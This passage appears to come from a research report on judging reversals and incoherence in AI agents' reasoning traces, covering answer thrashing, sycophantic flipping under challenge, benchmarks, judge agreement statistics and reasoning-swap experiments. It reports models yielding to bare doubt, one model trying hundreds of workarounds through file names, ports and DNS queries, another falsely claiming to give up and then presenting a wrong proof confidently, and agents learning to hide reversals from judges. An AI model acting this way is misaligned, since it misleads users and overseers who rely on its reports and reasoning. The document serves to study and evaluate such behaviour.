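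To exclude lucky changes, the judge must check whether a good reason caused the change. This is easiest when someone can rerun the agent from the step before the change. If the agent reverses its verdict in 19 of 20 reruns with the courier's record and in none of 20 without it, the record caused the reversal.

A single trace doesn't show whether the agent would have changed its answer without the evidence it cites. Suppose the courier's record arrives in the same message as an angry complaint, and the agent changes its answer and cites the record. It may have given in to the complaint and cited the record afterwards, and the text could look the same either way. Rerunning the agent with one piece of evidence removed can also mislead. If the record and a dated photograph would each have been enough to change the answer, removing either one leaves the change in place, so both look irrelevant.

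A revision is fully justified when the agent's evidence supports it and the agent made it because of that evidence. A withdrawal and the arrival of new information are better treated as clues to which sentences the judge should check. When the evidence supports a change but nothing shows why the agent made it, the judge should report that the change is supported and that its cause is unknown.

### Hard cases

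| What happens in the trace | Open withdrawal? | New information? | Evidence for the new claim? | Did a good reason cause it? | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "37 days" becomes "17 days" without comment | No | No | Yes | Unknown | Correct count, but a contradiction remains |
| The agent remembers an approval rule after planning to pay | Yes | No | Yes | Probably | Justified |
| The user asks "are you sure?" and the agent reverses a sound verdict | Often, with an apology | Hardly any | No | No | Unjustified |
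| The agent returns to its first verdict | Varies | Varies | Varies | Varies | Assess each change separately |
| The agent considers two dates before settling on one | Nothing to withdraw | Varies | Not applicable | Not applicable | No revision has occurred |

A silent correction leaves both counts in the trace. The agent may have recounted, or it may have written a different number by chance, and the judge can't tell which. The damage may be small if only the 17 affects the refund. But a sub-agent that reads the trace, or a program that summarizes it, could reuse the 37.

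A revision can be justified without new information if the agent has remembered a constraint it overlooked. Suppose the system prompt requires a manager's approval for refunds above $50. The agent plans to refund $80, then writes, "I forgot the approval rule, so I'll ask the manager first." This change is justified because it corrects a plan that ignored the rule, and a judge who marked it down would be penalising the correction. The judge should still confirm that the rule exists, since an agent can also "remember" a rule that nobody gave it.

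"Are you sure?" is usually weak evidence that an agent's answer is wrong. A customer who wants a refund will question a refusal whether or not it is correct, so the question shouldn't change the agent's confidence. A manager's question may carry more weight. If she questions 60% of wrong verdicts and 20% of right ones, an agent that was 90% confident should drop to 75% when she asks. That is a reason to recheck the verdict, but not to reverse it. A reversal is justified if the agent reopens the record and finds that it miscounted, but not if it only writes "I apologise for the error" and switches.

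An agent can change its answer and then change it back with good reason both times, as when the courier's record arrives and later turns out to describe a failed delivery attempt. If the agent instead drifts from "eligible" to "not eligible" and back without a reason, neither change is justified, even if the final verdict is right. A judge who compared only the first and last answers would miss both changes. An agent may also drop its first verdict for no reason, notice this, and restore it. In that case only the return is justified, because the original evidence still stands and nothing has outweighed it.

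Exploration is difficult to distinguish from a reversal because reasoning models often write tentative answers in confident language. In "So it's eligible. Hmm, wait", the model may be retracting a commitment or only trying out an answer. One practical sign of commitment is that the agent relied on the claim by building a plan on it, calling a tool or telling the user. If the agent abandoned the claim in the next sentence and nothing depended on it, the judge has little reason to record a reversal.

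### Answer thrashing

Some traces contain dozens of reversals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's capabilities and safety, uses the term "answer thrashing" for reasoning that switches back and forth between two candidate answers. Anthropic saw this in a number of cases during training.

In the published example, the model has to find the area S of a triangle. It reaches the equation

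−½S = −12

and multiplies both sides by −2 to get S = 24. It then gives the answer as 48. It notices the mistake, complains that it keeps writing 48 by accident, restates 24, and writes 48 again. At one point it blames a demon and writes, "Let me just accept that the answer is 48 and move on." It ends by deriving 24 once more and submitting 48.

Taken literally, the line about accepting 48 passes the withdrawal test, because the model gives up 24 and offers an explanation. It fails the other tests because no new information arrived and the equation supported 24 throughout. Each change from 48 back to 24 had a good reason, so a judge who counted every reversal as a fault would penalise the corrections along with the errors.

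This case is unusual because there is also evidence about the cause. Anthropic often observed thrashing on problems where training had rewarded a wrong answer, and here training had mistakenly given a higher reward for 48. Its researchers used an attribution graph, which traces how internal features contribute to an output, to follow the answer back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was reading the problem. They also used an activation oracle, which describes internal activity in words, and it produced explanations such as "the standard answer is 48". Both findings suggest that the model had memorised 48 before it did any algebra. However, they come from a single transcript, and the oracle's descriptions are themselves a model's interpretation.

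Anthropic revised this explanation in its system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Wrong rewards don't explain every case, because thrashing also occurs on things like variable names in code. The more general cause may be memorised sequences of text. *Answer Thrashing*, a page of notes on the card, describes the model trying to type "UseDefaultIfEmpty" but repeatedly producing "UseFieldNameByDefault".

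Such cases look more like writing errors than changes of mind. The model may have meant 24 all along and written 48 by mistake. Submitting 48 would then conflict with its conclusion, just as sending $800 conflicts with a plan to send $80. The trace is incoherent whether the model made a writing error or changed its mind.

Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in roughly 0.01% of training transcripts, and about 70% less often in Mythos Preview's training than in Opus 4.6's. If the 0.01% describes Mythos Preview, the rate for Opus 4.6 would be about 0.03%. The model usually recovers, but sometimes it gives up and returns something like an empty list. Anthropic saw no distressed thrashing in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6 and doesn't expect it to happen often outside training.

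Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a broader measure. Graders looked for transcripts with at least ten "answer reversions", in which the model seems to commit to an answer and then changes it. The share of such transcripts never exceeded 4% during Opus 5's post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant, but it exceeded 10% early in the post-training of its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

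These percentages can't be compared with the 0.01%, because most repeated changes of mind aren't thrashing. In one transcript, Opus 5 changed its answer to a probability question 30 times before committing to one. Anthropic describes both candidates, 1/3 and 2/5, as defensible. The model gave reasons for each, and at one point it put the odds between them at about even. Its mistake was to write "FINAL ANSWER: 1/3" when it had no settled view. The justified response would have been to explain that the question has two readings and answer both.

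The threshold of ten also catches only extreme cases. An agent that drops a sound verdict once without reason wouldn't reach it, but an agent that carefully corrects ten separate mistakes might.

### When models review their answers or face a challenge

Asking a model to check its work can correct mistakes, but it can also lead the model to replace correct answers with wrong ones. Huang and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) by having models review their answers without outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review. At least 4% of its answers must have gone from right to wrong, and more if the review also corrected some mistakes.

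The starting accuracy matters a great deal here. Let a be the share of answers that are right before the review, h the share of right answers that the review makes wrong, and g the share of wrong answers that it makes right. Accuracy after the review is

a(1 − h) + (1 − a)g.

This is higher than a only if

g / h > a / (1 − a).

For a model that starts at 50% accuracy, the review helps if it is more likely to correct a wrong answer than to spoil a right one. At 95.5%, it has to be more than 21 times as likely. A strong model can therefore lose accuracy by reviewing its answers even if it is fairly good at spotting mistakes. Measuring how well a model revises requires both rates, g and h, because a change in overall accuracy gives neither.

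In the FlipFlop experiment (2023), Laban and colleagues gave ten models classification tasks, then questioned each answer with a phrase such as "Are you sure?" The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and average accuracy fell by 17%. The challenges contained no information about the task, so most of these changes were probably based only on the user's apparent doubt, though some may have come from rechecking the answer.

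In *SycEval*, Fanous and colleagues (2025) challenged three models, including GPT-4o, on their answers to mathematical and medical questions. The objections ranged from a simple denial to an argument with citations. The models changed their answers in 58.2% of cases, from wrong to right in 43.5% of all cases and from right to wrong in 14.7%.

The larger share of improvements doesn't show that yielding was sensible, because it depends partly on how many answers were wrong to begin with, and a model that gives way to every objection will sometimes correct a mistake. Such corrections pass the evidence test, but if the user's insistence caused them, the model was right by luck. If the objection includes a sound argument, however, that argument can justify the change.

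These rates come from older models, and newer results are harder to compare. In Zhao and colleagues' 2026 experiments, prompts without a misleading clue changed fewer than one in ten of Qwen3-Coder-30B's answers. That is far below the FlipFlop average, but the tasks and wording also differed, so it doesn't establish that models have become less likely to change their answers.

Anthropic reports two figures that don't measure how often a model abandons a correct answer when someone questions it. The first is a set of sycophancy scores for Opus 4.6, which were near zero on simulated user prompts and measure flattery and agreement in general. The second is a "flip rate" of 8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's researchers asked the model to choose between two situations 30 times, with different wordings and orders, and counted how often an answer differed from the model's majority answer. Each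 answer came from a separate query, so the model never abandoned anything it had said earlier.

### BeliefShift

A good test should include some cases where a model ought to change its position and others where it ought to keep it. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) applies this idea to long conversations, but it tracks the user's beliefs rather than the model's. It classifies a change in those beliefs as "revision" when evidence causes it and "drift" when the model's own influence causes it. The model has to estimate what the user now thinks about a subject such as a medical treatment, and the benchmark measures how well its estimates follow the user's actual views.

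The dataset contains 2,400 simulated histories of 10 to 50 sessions each, covering health, politics, personal values and products. Between sessions, the user's belief may stay the same, change because of new evidence, or contradict an earlier position. In a fourth kind of session, no evidence appears, but the model has an opportunity to nudge the user towards a different view. Annotators scored the user's position on several scales from −1 to 1 and consulted a log of any new evidence.

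To separate revision from drift, Myakala and colleagues use an Evidence Sensitivity Index:

ESI = (share of evidence sessions in which the estimate changes) − (share of drift sessions in which it changes).

A change counts if the estimate moves by more than 0.15. If a model changes its estimate in 80% of the sessions with evidence and in 20% of those designed to invite drift, it scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A model that changes its estimate every time scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that never changes it also scores 0.

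The index doesn't measure causes, although the definitions of revision and drift depend on them. It records whether evidence was present when the estimate changed, which makes it a version of the new-information test. A model that changed its estimate for a bad reason would still get credit if evidence happened to appear in the same session. The direction of the change makes no difference either. A separate score, Belief Revision Accuracy, covers that by comparing the model's error with the size of the user's real change. If the user moved from 0.8 to 0.2 on one scale and the model estimated 0.3, the score would be about

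1 − 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.83.

The models had these scores when they could retrieve five earlier sessions:

| Model | Belief Revision Accuracy | Resistance to drift | Evidence Sensitivity Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
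| Llama 3 8B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.19 |

Myakala and colleagues conclude that all the models face a trade-off between adapting to real changes and resisting drift, but their table shows it only among the top three, and GPT-4o accounts for most of it. Among the five models from Llama 3 8B up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, those that tracked real changes better also resisted drift better.

The drift score is also hard to interpret. It compares the direction the model's estimate moved with the direction the user's belief moved. In a session without evidence, the user's belief shouldn't move, so there is no direction to compare. If the annotated change is zero, the formula gives a perfect score whatever the model does. The Evidence Sensitivity Index avoids this problem and is the more useful of the two. All the models tested date from 2024, and the benchmark treats evidence as either present or absent, regardless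 of its strength.

The same method would work for an agent's own commitments. Researchers could run the refund case many times with the courier's record arriving after the first verdict, and many times with only "are you sure?" instead. An agent that reversed its verdict in 90% of the first group and 10% of the second would score 0.8. Researchers would also need to check that the agent changed to the verdict the record supports, and to include some records too weak to justify a change.

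### Unjustified persistence

An agent that ignores the courier's record and pays anyway may produce a consistent trace, in which it writes "eligible" at the start and acts on that at the end. A judge who looks only for reversals will miss the agent's failure to change its decision. To find this fault, the judge has to check at each piece of relevant information whether the agent should have kept its earlier commitments.

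An agent is often right to keep a commitment, as it was after the first contrary report about order 4417. Keeping it becomes unjustified when the contrary evidence is strong enough to require a different verdict or plan, or when the agent gives no weight to evidence that should at least have made it check. The "belief inertia" that Jenkins found is a clear example.

An agent can also keep following a plan after the reasons for it no longer hold. Anthropic describes a case in which Mythos Preview had to answer a simple question with a command-line tool that returned no output. It made 847 attempts, trying to get the output out through file names, network ports and DNS queries (the requests that computers use to look up web addresses). One of its code comments read "This is getting desperate". It eventually drafted an apology for being unable to answer.

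The early attempts were sensible, since each new method might have revealed what was wrong. Suppose there was a 50% chance that a workaround existed, and that each attempt had an independent 5% chance of finding it if it did. After 12 failures, the chance that a workaround existed would still be about 35%. After 100, it would be about 0.6%. The real attempts weren't independent and nobody knows the right starting figure, but several hundred failures are strong evidence that no workaround existed under almost any assumptions. The agent kept revising its methods but kept the same plan, so counting its changes would make it look flexible.

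An agent can also say it is giving up and then continue. In another transcript, Mythos Preview tried to prove an inequality that couldn't be proved as stated. It soon noticed that the problem was underspecified, but Anthropic reports that it then claimed to give up, carried on, tried a trivial version of the proof 56 times, and finally presented an incorrect proof with confidence. A judge who accepted the claim would record a revision that never happened. Anthropic chose both transcripts to illustrate a problem, so they can't be used to estimate how common it is.

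Penalising every reversal would encourage this fault. Suppose an agent scores 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, but loses c points whenever it changes its verdict. Let q be the probability that the new verdict is right. Changing has an expected score of q − c, and keeping the old verdict has 1 − q, so changing pays only if

q > (1 + c) / 2.

With no penalty, the agent should change once the new verdict is more likely than the old one. With a penalty of 0.6, it should wait until q exceeds 0.8. The refund agent that received a series of independent contrary reports would change after the third report without the penalty, when q is 0.75, but would wait for the fourth with it, when q rises to 0.9. If the penalty is 1 or more, no amount of evidence makes changing worthwhile.

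Penalising only unjustified reversals removes most of this pressure, but some remains because judges make mistakes. If a judge wrongly faults 20% of justified changes and the penalty is 0.6, an agent with good reasons loses 0.12 on average. The threshold is then 0.56 instead of 0.8, so the third report is enough again. A penalty for unjustified persistence would lower the threshold.

An agent trained under a penalty for visible reversals might also learn to hide them. It could replace "eligible" with "not eligible" and never mention the first verdict again, or avoid stating any verdict until its final answer. Either habit would improve its score but make it harder to find out from the trace why it refused the refund.

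## How reliably incoherence can be judged from the written trace

People who judge traces for incoherence may disagree about what a trace shows, and even when they agree, the trace may not show how the agent reached its action. For example, they may all see that a refund agent wrote both "eligible" and "not eligible" without knowing which statement, if either, led it to issue the refund.

### Cohen's kappa

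Two judges who guess at random will still agree on some traces. Cohen's kappa, written κ, measures how far two judges agree beyond that level:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, provides a real example. Twelve models solved mathematical word problems in 11 languages, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each wrong answer came from noticing a required part of the problem and then dropping or misusing it. That is a form of incoherence, much like accepting that a refund needs a manager's approval and then paying without it. Native speakers answered the same question about 142 of the wrong answers:

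| | People: yes | People: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: yes | 38 | 56 | 94 |
| Claude: no | 14 | 34 | 48 |
| Total | 52 | 90 | 142 |

They agreed on 38 + 34 = 72 cases, so pₒ = 72/142 ≈ 0.507. Claude said yes in 66.2% of cases and the people in 36.6%. If their answers had been unrelated, both would have said yes in 0.662 × 0.366 ≈ 24.2% of cases and no in 0.338 × 0.634 ≈ 21.4%, so pₑ ≈ 0.457. Then

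κ = (0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457) ≈ 0.09.

The people and the model agreed about half the time, only slightly more than chance alone would have produced. But their kappa was 0.932 on whether the final answer was correct, so they had little trouble reading the transcripts.

### How instructions and labels change the verdict

Low agreement can mean that nobody can apply a category consistently, or that one judge applies it unusually. To find out which, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language label the same 142 cases. On the 121 cases where the second speaker gave a definite answer, the two groups of speakers agreed with a kappa of 0.659, while each group's kappa with Claude was below 0.1.

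The same Claude model then received the people's instructions word for word, including their narrower definition and their example. On the 106 cases where everyone gave a definite answer, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636, so most of the disagreement had come from the original prompt. The people may have agreed partly because they had all read the same example, and a different example might have produced a different result.

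Pandya and colleagues saw a similar effect when a generic coherence prompt flagged 86% of runs, while their definition of strained coherence flagged 36%. The list of labels matters too. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) kept the same judges and prompts but changed the labels, which raised agreement with experts from 0.516 to 0.682. These agreement figures cover only broad areas, such as reasoning and planning.

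When a judge has to choose one label for each failure, the counts can also depend on the order in which it considers the labels. In Beesetty's data, half of the failures had evidence for more than one category, and a program assigned the first category that matched. The share of failures it attributed to dropping a requirement ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, depending on the order in which it tested the categories. Gao and colleagues' count of "reasoning discontinuities" has the same weakness, because their judge considers that type last. Letting the judge apply several labels to a failure avoids the problem.

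A mistake in the test can also make coherent reasoning look incoherent. In two of the word problems, the Bengali and Chinese translations left out that one man's puppies had spots. Most models solved the problem as translated and answered 11%, but the answer key said 89%. Claude found a dropped requirement in 83.9% of the Bengali cases, while the first group of people found one in 12.9%. Similarly, if a judge's answer key had the wrong delivery date for order 4417, a refund agent that reasoned correctly from the right date could seem to have ignored the evidence.

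### MAST and agreement on a single category

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed MAST, the list of 14 failure types that Sebin and colleagues used for IT incidents. They began with 150 traces from multi-agent systems. Then, in each of three rounds, three annotators independently labelled five new traces, discussed their disagreements, and revised the definitions, sometimes adding, merging or removing types. Their average kappa reached 0.88.

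This figure comes from people who had developed the definitions together and spent about 10 hours settling their disagreements. Someone who had only read the definitions might agree with the group less. In a further round, human annotators applied the finished definitions to two systems that hadn't been used to build the list, and their agreement was 0.79.

The researchers also used OpenAI's o1 as a judge model. When the prompt contained only the definitions, o1's kappa with the human experts was 0.58. Adding labelled examples raised it to 0.77. With the examples, o1 found 77% of the experts' labels, up from 62%, and the experts agreed with 83% of o1's labels, up from 68%.

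One of the 14 types is reasoning-action mismatch, which Cemri and colleagues define as a discrepancy between an agent's reasoning and its actions. They report a prevalence of 13.2%, second only to repeated steps at 15.7%. The percentages for all 14 types add up to 100, so 13.2% appears to be a share of the recorded failures rather than of the traces. It therefore can't be compared with the mismatch rates of 31% to 94% that Sebin and colleagues found, which are shares of failed runs.

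Most of the labels in the full dataset also come from a model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)* lists 1,242 traces that o1 labelled, while three human experts each labelled 21.

High agreement on the whole list doesn't show that judges agree on reasoning-action mismatch. If the 0.88 were an average over the 14 types, for instance, it could combine a kappa of 0.62 on reasoning-action mismatch with 0.90 on each of the other 13. Cemri and colleagues warn that automated judges may confuse types with similar symptoms.

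Other studies show how much agreement can vary within one list. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025), two experts had an average kappa of 0.76, but the figures for individual failures ranged from 0.65 to 0.88. For neglected contradictions, it was 0.72. The three annotators in *Repair or Resample?* (2026) reached 0.811 on the type of step at which a run failed, but only 0.374 on whether it had repeated itself or stalled. (These last two figures use Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two judges.)

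Raw agreement can also overstate how reliably judges identify rare faults. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) reports 99% raw agreement on a category called "the contradiction unravel", but a kappa of only 0.49 to 0.65. For example, if two judges each flag 11 of 1,000 traces as contradictory, but only 6 of these are the same, they disagree on just 10 traces. Their raw agreement is 99%, mostly because they both say no to almost everything, while their kappa is about 0.54. For finding contradictions, it matters more that each judge missed 5 of the 11 traces the other flagged.

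A category can also change when researchers apply it to a different kind of agent. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adapted MAST for single agents and reclassified reasoning-action mismatches as either tool errors or "grounding" errors, meaning errors in connecting the plan to what is on the screen. The same run could therefore count as incoherent in one study and as a tool error in another. A kappa for one judge model also does not apply to another. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) cites o1's kappa of 0.77 as a reference point for its own MAST labels, but Gemini 3.1 Pro produced those labels.

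### Galileo's accuracy figures

Galileo compared its coherence rubric with labels from human experts. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the results were:

| Experts' label | Judge says coherent | Judge says incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent | 96.5% | 3.5% |
| Incoherent | 21.0% | 79.0% |

The judge failed to flag about one in five of the samples that experts called incoherent. Its F1 for finding incoherent samples was 0.87, compared with roughly 0.5 for GPT-4 in Liu and colleagues' tests, which used different tasks and definitions.

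These figures come from an internal dataset of unstated size, and nobody outside the company has checked them. Galileo doesn't report how often its experts agreed. If they often disagreed, another expert might have sided with the judge on some of the cases counted as errors.

The judge's published precision and recall imply that about half of the samples were incoherent and its kappa with the experts was about 0.75. Incoherent traces are probably much less common in ordinary use, which would make a flag less reliable. If 50 of every 1,000 traces were incoherent, a judge with the same error rates would correctly flag about 40 of them and wrongly flag about 33 of the other 950. Almost half of its flags would be false alarms, compared with about 4% in Galileo's data.

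### Yes-or-no scores, severity and repair

A yes-or-no score doesn't show which steps clash or how serious the fault is. A refund agent that miscounts the days in a note nobody uses gets the same score as one that sends $800 instead of $80. Galileo converts its verdicts into a score from 0 to 100, with 31 to 69 labelled "mixed coherence", but it calls this a confidence score. A score of 50 could therefore mean that the judge gave different verdicts when asked repeatedly, not that the fault is moderately serious.

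A judge should also be able to answer "unclear", because a forced yes or no hides uncertainty. In Beesetty's study, the second group of people answered "unclear" for 21 of the 142 cases, and Claude did for 26 once its instructions allowed it.

Judges should decide whether a fault exists without considering its severity, which matters when someone decides what to do about it. If a trace gives the same count as both "17 days" and "37 days", it contradicts itself whether $80 or $80,000 depends on the count. The severity of the contradiction depends on facts outside the trace, such as whether the shop can recover the money. If one score covered both questions, two judges who agreed about the contradiction could still give different scores because they disagreed about its severity.

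An agent may contradict itself and later repair the error. Suppose it writes "17 days" at step 4 and "37 days" at step 5, then recounts at step 6 and withdraws the 37. The contradiction is present at step 5 and resolved at step 6. If nothing depended on the wrong count, the repair removes almost all the harm. If the agent had already emailed the customer a refusal based on it, the repair came too late to prevent that. A useful record would list the contradictory steps, any action that relied on them, and the step at which the agent resolved the conflict.

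Judges may fail to recognise that an agent has resolved a conflict. Pandya and colleagues' judge misclassified three of the successful Gemma runs it flagged, in which the agent had hedged or double-checked and then resolved the conflict.

### Whether written reasoning is faithful

Even if judges agree that a trace is coherent, its reasoning may not be faithful, meaning that it does not reflect what produced the agent's action. The reasoning may have no effect on the action, or it may affect the action but omit something else that mattered. For example, an angry email might lead the refund agent to write that an order is eligible, and the agent might then issue the refund because of what it wrote. The reasoning would have caused the refund but would not mention the email's anger.

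Several studies have found that written reasoning is often incomplete. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found models mentioned the hints they used in fewer than 20% of cases. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites work by Barez and colleagues showing that agents' plans and reasons for using tools may be justifications after the fact. Okcu and colleagues found that an agent's preferred action usually settled before its text stated a choice.

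*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares models' written steps with estimates of the answers they had internally settled on. In one case, the model seemed to change its answer internally but kept writing consistent reasoning that didn't mention the change, so a judge reading the trace would find no reversal. The finding depends on the accuracy of the estimates, but it shows why a coherent trace can't rule out an unexplained change of answer.

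There is also strong evidence that written reasoning affects what agents do. Mouseli and Moayedi had file-moving agents make the same decisions after different text. Without reasoning, 49% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. With its own reasoning, the rate fell to 6%. Replacing the reasoning with the same number of dots left the rate at 47%, so the agent benefited from the content of the reasoning and not just from having more text to process.

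### Swapping an agent's reasoning

In experiments published in October 2026, two groups of researchers gave agents reasoning written for a different situation. Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file started locked or unlocked, and had the model write reasoning for each. They then gave the agent with the locked file the reasoning written for the unlocked file.

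| Situation | Qwen3-8B moves the file | Qwen3.5-9B moves the file |
|---|---|---|
| Locked file, own reasoning | 0 of 114 | 0 of 104 |
| Locked file, reasoning for the unlocked version | 43 of 114 | 41 of 104 |
| Unlocked file, own reasoning | 45 of 114 | 41 of 104 |

When the researchers kept the reasoning fixed and changed only the history, the agents moved the file almost as often when the history showed it was locked as when it was unlocked. The decision to move the file changed in at most two pairs.

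They repeated the test with files whose locks had changed once since the start. Qwen3-8B again followed the supplied reasoning, moving the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 when it used its own. Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file in only 12 of 303 pairs, compared with 7 when it used its own reasoning. Its own reasoning had made it cautious about moving these files whether or not they were locked, so swapping the reasoning made little difference.

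In another test, the researchers edited only the sentences in the model's own reasoning that stated whether the file was locked. This changed the agent's move in just one pair. The edited lock status presumably contradicted the plan in the same reasoning, and the agent followed the plan. A contradiction can therefore appear in a trace without affecting what the agent does.

Okcu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with their grid-world agent. They took the prompt from one decision and added the beginning of the reasoning from another, which had led to a different move. Across 396 such combinations, the move that matched the borrowed reasoning had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much reasoning they included, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the agent's original move from that prompt. Even the first tenth of the borrowed reasoning had this effect, perhaps because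 it misled the agent about its position on the map.

These results come from three fairly small open models on artificial tasks, and a stronger model might notice that the reasoning didn't fit its situation. They show that the text can control the action, but not that the agent's own text fully explains why the agent wrote it. They are compatible with the finding that models often don't mention hints, because a hint can affect the reasoning without appearing in it, and the reasoning can then determine the action.

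### Missing, hidden and summarised reasoning

Judges often can't see all of an agent's reasoning. Cemri and colleagues found that Manus, a commercial agent, completed 60% of their programming tasks, but they couldn't classify its failures because the company doesn't provide full traces. Reasoning can also be available but separate from the answers. In Wang's poker experiments, DeepSeek-Reasoner returned its reasoning in its own field, and a program that searched the answers for stated decisions found them in fewer than 1% of cases.

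Cutting a trace short can create false disagreements between judges. In Beesetty's study, Claude and the first group of native speakers disagreed in only four cases about whether a final answer was correct, and all four involved incomplete text. In two of them, the shortened document given to the native speaker no longer contained the answer that Claude could see.

A summary of an agent's reasoning may omit or obscure a conflict in the original. For example, "Checked the order and confirmed that it was eligible" could describe an agent that read the date once, or one that changed its verdict three times. A judge who reads only the summary can assess its coherence, but not that of the original reasoning. A bad summary could also introduce a contradiction that wasn't in the original.

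Galileo's rubric has only two scores and does not penalise missing reasoning, so an agent that writes nothing can get the same 1 as an agent whose reasoning a judge has read and found coherent. A developer comparing the two might conclude that they reason equally well. If the score also affected training, agents could learn to write less of their reasoning.

A third result, "not enough reasoning to assess", would solve this. It should apply only to the reasoning, because a judge can still compare tool calls with each other and with the final answer. If an agent refunds $80 without explanation and then tells the customer that the shop refused the refund, the judge can still see the conflict.

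Very short reasoning may need the same treatment. Among the third of Qwen runs with the least written reasoning, those flagged by Pandya and colleagues' judge failed 31 percentage points less often than unflagged runs. In the other two-thirds, flagged runs failed more often. The researchers think the judge was reacting to isolated words in the short traces without enough context to interpret them.

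### Incoherence in the text or in the process

A judge can treat incoherence as a property of the text, so that a trace is incoherent if its steps conflict, whatever produced them. A judge who finds "17 days", "30-day limit" and "not eligible" in a trace can conclude that it contains a contradiction, but not that the agent believed all three claims or was confused.

Someone judging incoherence doesn't need to assume that the reasoning is faithful, and anyone with the trace can check the verdict. Wang, for example, could show that Haiku had misapplied its own stated rule without assuming that the rule was good poker.

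The main objection is that this view can reward good writing. An agent that decides for a bad reason but writes a tidy justification will pass, while one that reasons well but types the wrong number will fail. If the goal is an agent that decides well, contradictions between sentences seem to matter only as signs of bad reasoning.

The alternative is to treat incoherence as evidence about the process that produced the text. A judge may then draw conclusions about how the agent reached its decision, but they will be uncertain. For example, suppose that 20% of an agent's decisions come from a faulty process. Suppose also that a faulty process produces a visible contradiction 30% of the time, and a sound one does so 5% of the time because of writing errors. After seeing a contradiction, the judge should put the probability of a faulty process at

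(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.6.

After seeing no contradiction, the judge should lower the probability of a bad process only slightly, from 20% to about 16%. With these figures, a contradiction is much stronger evidence of a bad process than a coherent trace is of a good one. The less faithfully the trace reflects the agent's actual reasoning, the less either should change the judge's estimate.

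| What the judge sees | Conclusion about the text | Conclusion about the process |
|---|---|---|
| "Eligible" and "not eligible", neither withdrawn | It contains a contradiction | Something may have gone wrong, or the agent may have made a writing error |
| Coherent reasoning and a matching refund | The judge found no incoherence | Weak evidence that the agent paid for the reasons it gave |
| A coherent summary and a matching refund | The summary is coherent | Weaker evidence still |
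| A refund with no reasoning | There is no reasoning to assess | The trace doesn't show why the agent paid |
| Reruns in which the agent pays only with the order record | The original verdict stands | The record probably caused the payment |

The swap experiments are a reason to care about the written text even if it poorly reflects the process that produced it. A refund agent that writes "eligible" by accident may then issue the refund because of that word, and another agent or an employee may also rely on the trace.

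For most audits, it is better to judge whether the text is coherent and report any conclusion about the process separately, with its evidence. This matters most for reversals, where the trace can show that the courier's record supported the agent's new verdict but not that it caused the change.
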